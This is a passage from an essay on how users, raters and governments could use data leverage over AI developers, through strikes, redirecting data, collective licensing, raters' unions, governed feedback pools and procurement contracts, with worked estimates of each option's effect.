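Data leverage is the bargaining power people have when they can give, withhold or redirect data that a developer needs. Vincent, who proposed the opt-in flywheel, describes in *Flywheels and Bargaining Power* how contributors to a shared pool could use this leverage. They could stop labelling good and bad chats for a while, limit how much data they release each month, or allow new chats to be used only for evaluation until a developer met their conditions. Speakers of a rare language could withhold their data until they had an agreement.

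#### Withholding

A strike works if the developer needs fresh data and can't easily replace it. If doubling the feedback improves a model's capability by 3.5% or 11%, as in the earlier examples, losing a tenth of it would reduce the next model's capability by about 0.5% or 1.6%. A tenth of ChatGPT's users is over 70 million people, so organising them would take enormous effort for a small effect. Fifty surgeons who supply most of a vendor's surgical feedback could do more damage and would be much easier to organise.

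Strikes can also backfire. If group Y stopped rating career advice in protest, the reward model would learn only from group X, 80% of whom prefer the brisk answer. The strikers would get a model that suited them less, and the developer might not notice any loss of quality. Contributors also can't use a strike to withdraw data they have already released under a permanent licence.

#### Redirecting

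Users can give their chats to a competitor or a public project instead. This takes fewer people, because 10,000 good comparisons help a small project much more than they help OpenAI. But it pressures OpenAI only if the recipient can use the data to build a model that people would switch to. Since users can usually donate a copy and keep using ChatGPT, OpenAI may lose nothing in the meantime.

#### Licensing together

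A group can also sell access. Vincent's model is Wikimedia Enterprise, which charges large organisations for a higher level of access to Wikipedia's data, although the data is free to everyone. A feedback pool could similarly charge for fast delivery, quality checks or collections made to order. To charge for the data itself, it would have to exclude people who don't pay, which is difficult once anyone has published a copy.

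Developers might even support stricter rules. In the Data Leverage Newsletter's *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit*, Vincent imagines an American lab that is about to lose $5 billion in contracts to a cheaper model distilled from its own. New rules would cost the lab $3 billion in payments for data but stop the copying, leaving it $2 billion better off. This depends on enforcement, because the lab would lose money if the rules saved less than 60% of the contracts. American developers haven't managed to stop distillation so far, so they have reason to doubt that the rules would save enough contracts to cover the payments.

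### Trusts, donations and unions

Individual users can't negotiate with Google, so most proposals rely on an organisation to act for them. In a data trust, trustees would manage people's data and have a legal duty to act in their interest. A trust for chatbot users could collect exported chats, license them to developers that met its conditions and sue those that broke the contract. No such trust is known to have won terms from a major AI developer. A new trust would have nothing to offer until it had many members, so people have little reason to join early.

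Data donation has produced more. It has given researchers chat histories and, through FairFare, influenced legislation. The EU's Data Governance Act also lets non-profits that collect donated data for the public good join an official register. Registration may lead donors to trust an organisation more, but it doesn't oblige developers to use the data or offer anything in return.

Raters have more direct leverage than users because developers pay for their work and plan training around it. In January 2023, raters who judged Google's search results for a contractor won a raise to at least $14 an hour after campaigning with the Alphabet Workers Union. Some had been earning $10. In 2025, during a dispute over pay and conditions, another Google contractor, GlobalLogic, laid off more than 200 people who had worked on products including Gemini. Some of the workers called the layoffs retaliation.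 There is no sign that either dispute gave raters a say in the instructions they followed.

American law makes organising harder for people whom vendors treat as independent contractors. It protects employees who form a union but doesn't protect contractors, who may break competition law if they agree on prices together. The misclassification suits against Scale and Surge could therefore affect raters' bargaining power as well as their back pay. EU law is more permissive. In 2022 guidelines, the European Commission said that competition law doesn't prevent self-employed people from bargaining collectively if their situation is comparable to that of employees, and it included people who work through digital platforms.

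Besides pay, a raters' union could demand enough time to read both answers, the right to mark a question as badly framed, and an exception to confidentiality for reporting harmful instructions. Some of these demands would cost developers little, and better working conditions would probably improve the data too.

### Who benefits from free feedback?

All these routes could make more feedback public, which might strengthen the companies that people wanted to rein in. Vincent concedes in the Data Leverage Newsletter that open sharing may favour private companies with more computing power over non-profits and public AI projects. Open sharing can also weaken other people's bargaining position. If volunteers publish 100,000 comparisons of legal advice, lawyers who hoped to sell their own comparisons will get less for them.

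The objection is weaker when a small developer mainly lacks data. Suppose a large developer has a million useful comparisons, a small one has 10,000, and a public pool adds 100,000 to each. The large developer then has 10 times as much feedback as the small one, down from 100 times. If capability grows as the amount of feedback to the power 0.05, the small developer's model improves by about 13% and the large one's by 0.5%. But this assumes that both can afford to train on the new data. If the small developer can't, the pool helps only the large one.

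Guanaco and *mR3*'s reward models suggest that small teams benefit from published feedback. Nobody can compare their gains with those of large developers, because large developers don't have to disclose what they trained on.

Vincent proposes a governed pool, in which each contribution has its own licence and a record of where it came from. Contributors could give their chats away, let developers use them only under certain conditions, or require payment to an organisation. He also suggests agreeing on which kinds of organisation, such as universities or non-profits, may freely train on particular public collections. People could still publish their data openly.

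A conditional licence might let universities and small companies use the data for free but require large developers to pay or publish how they use it. This fits the purpose of a public pool better than giving everyone the same rights. However, a licence can't stop a company from training in secret, and a small developer might pass the data on or distil it into a model that a large developer then copies. Serious enforcement would probably take something like the Commission's storage rules and yearly audits for Google's data. A volunteer project couldn't afford that, and its users might not accept it.

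Conditions also make data harder to combine. If one collection requires users to share improvements, another bans commercial use and a third charges a fee, a start-up may be unable to use them together. A pool should therefore probably reserve conditions for scarce and valuable data, such as expert judgements or feedback in a language with few speakers, and release ordinary comparisons freely. It has to decide before publication because it can't later revoke a licence such as CC BY, which lets anyone reuse material if they credit the source.

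### What governments can require when they pay

A government that buys AI services can ask for feedback data in the contract, without first proving that a developer has a monopoly. Some governments already control what vendors may do with their data. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to write contracts that stop vendors from training commercial AI on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent. This keeps feedback away from developers but doesn't make it available to anyone else.

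A government could go further and require the vendor to:

- hand over its employees' ratings together with the prompts and answers, in a format that other systems can read;
- let public bodies use those answers to train and evaluate other models;
- show independent auditors who rated the model's answers and what instructions they followed.

Developers would probably resist the second condition most, because it permits distillation. A government could limit it to training reward models, or to models for public services.

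Suppose 50,000 civil servants send ten prompts a day each. At one rating per 10,000 prompts, they would produce 50 ratings a day. If the contract required the chatbot to show two answers to one prompt in 500, and staff chose between them half the time, they would make 500 comparisons a day, or about 110,000 in a working year. That is about half the size of compar:IA's merged dataset. Much of this data would be too sensitive to publish, since the prompts might include tax files or medical records. Civil servants' preferences also don't represent the public's, although they could be very useful for a model that drafts official letters.

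A government can also set aside money for feedback from the public. At the $5.24 per comparison estimated earlier for paid raters, 2% of a $10 million contract would buy about 38,000 comparisons, nearly as many as HelpSteer3 contains. The government could recruit a representative sample, get permission before work started to publish the feedback, and choose the licence. The US Air Force and Army have already been customers of Surge, a data vendor.

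A vendor will accept these conditions only if it wants the contract more than it dislikes them. The United States has enough buying power for that, but Lithuania alone probably doesn't. Small countries could buy together, for instance through the group that is adapting compar:IA to new languages. They could also attach the conditions to grants. A university or start-up that depends on public money to train a model is much more likely than OpenAI to agree to publish its feedback data and explain how it collected them.
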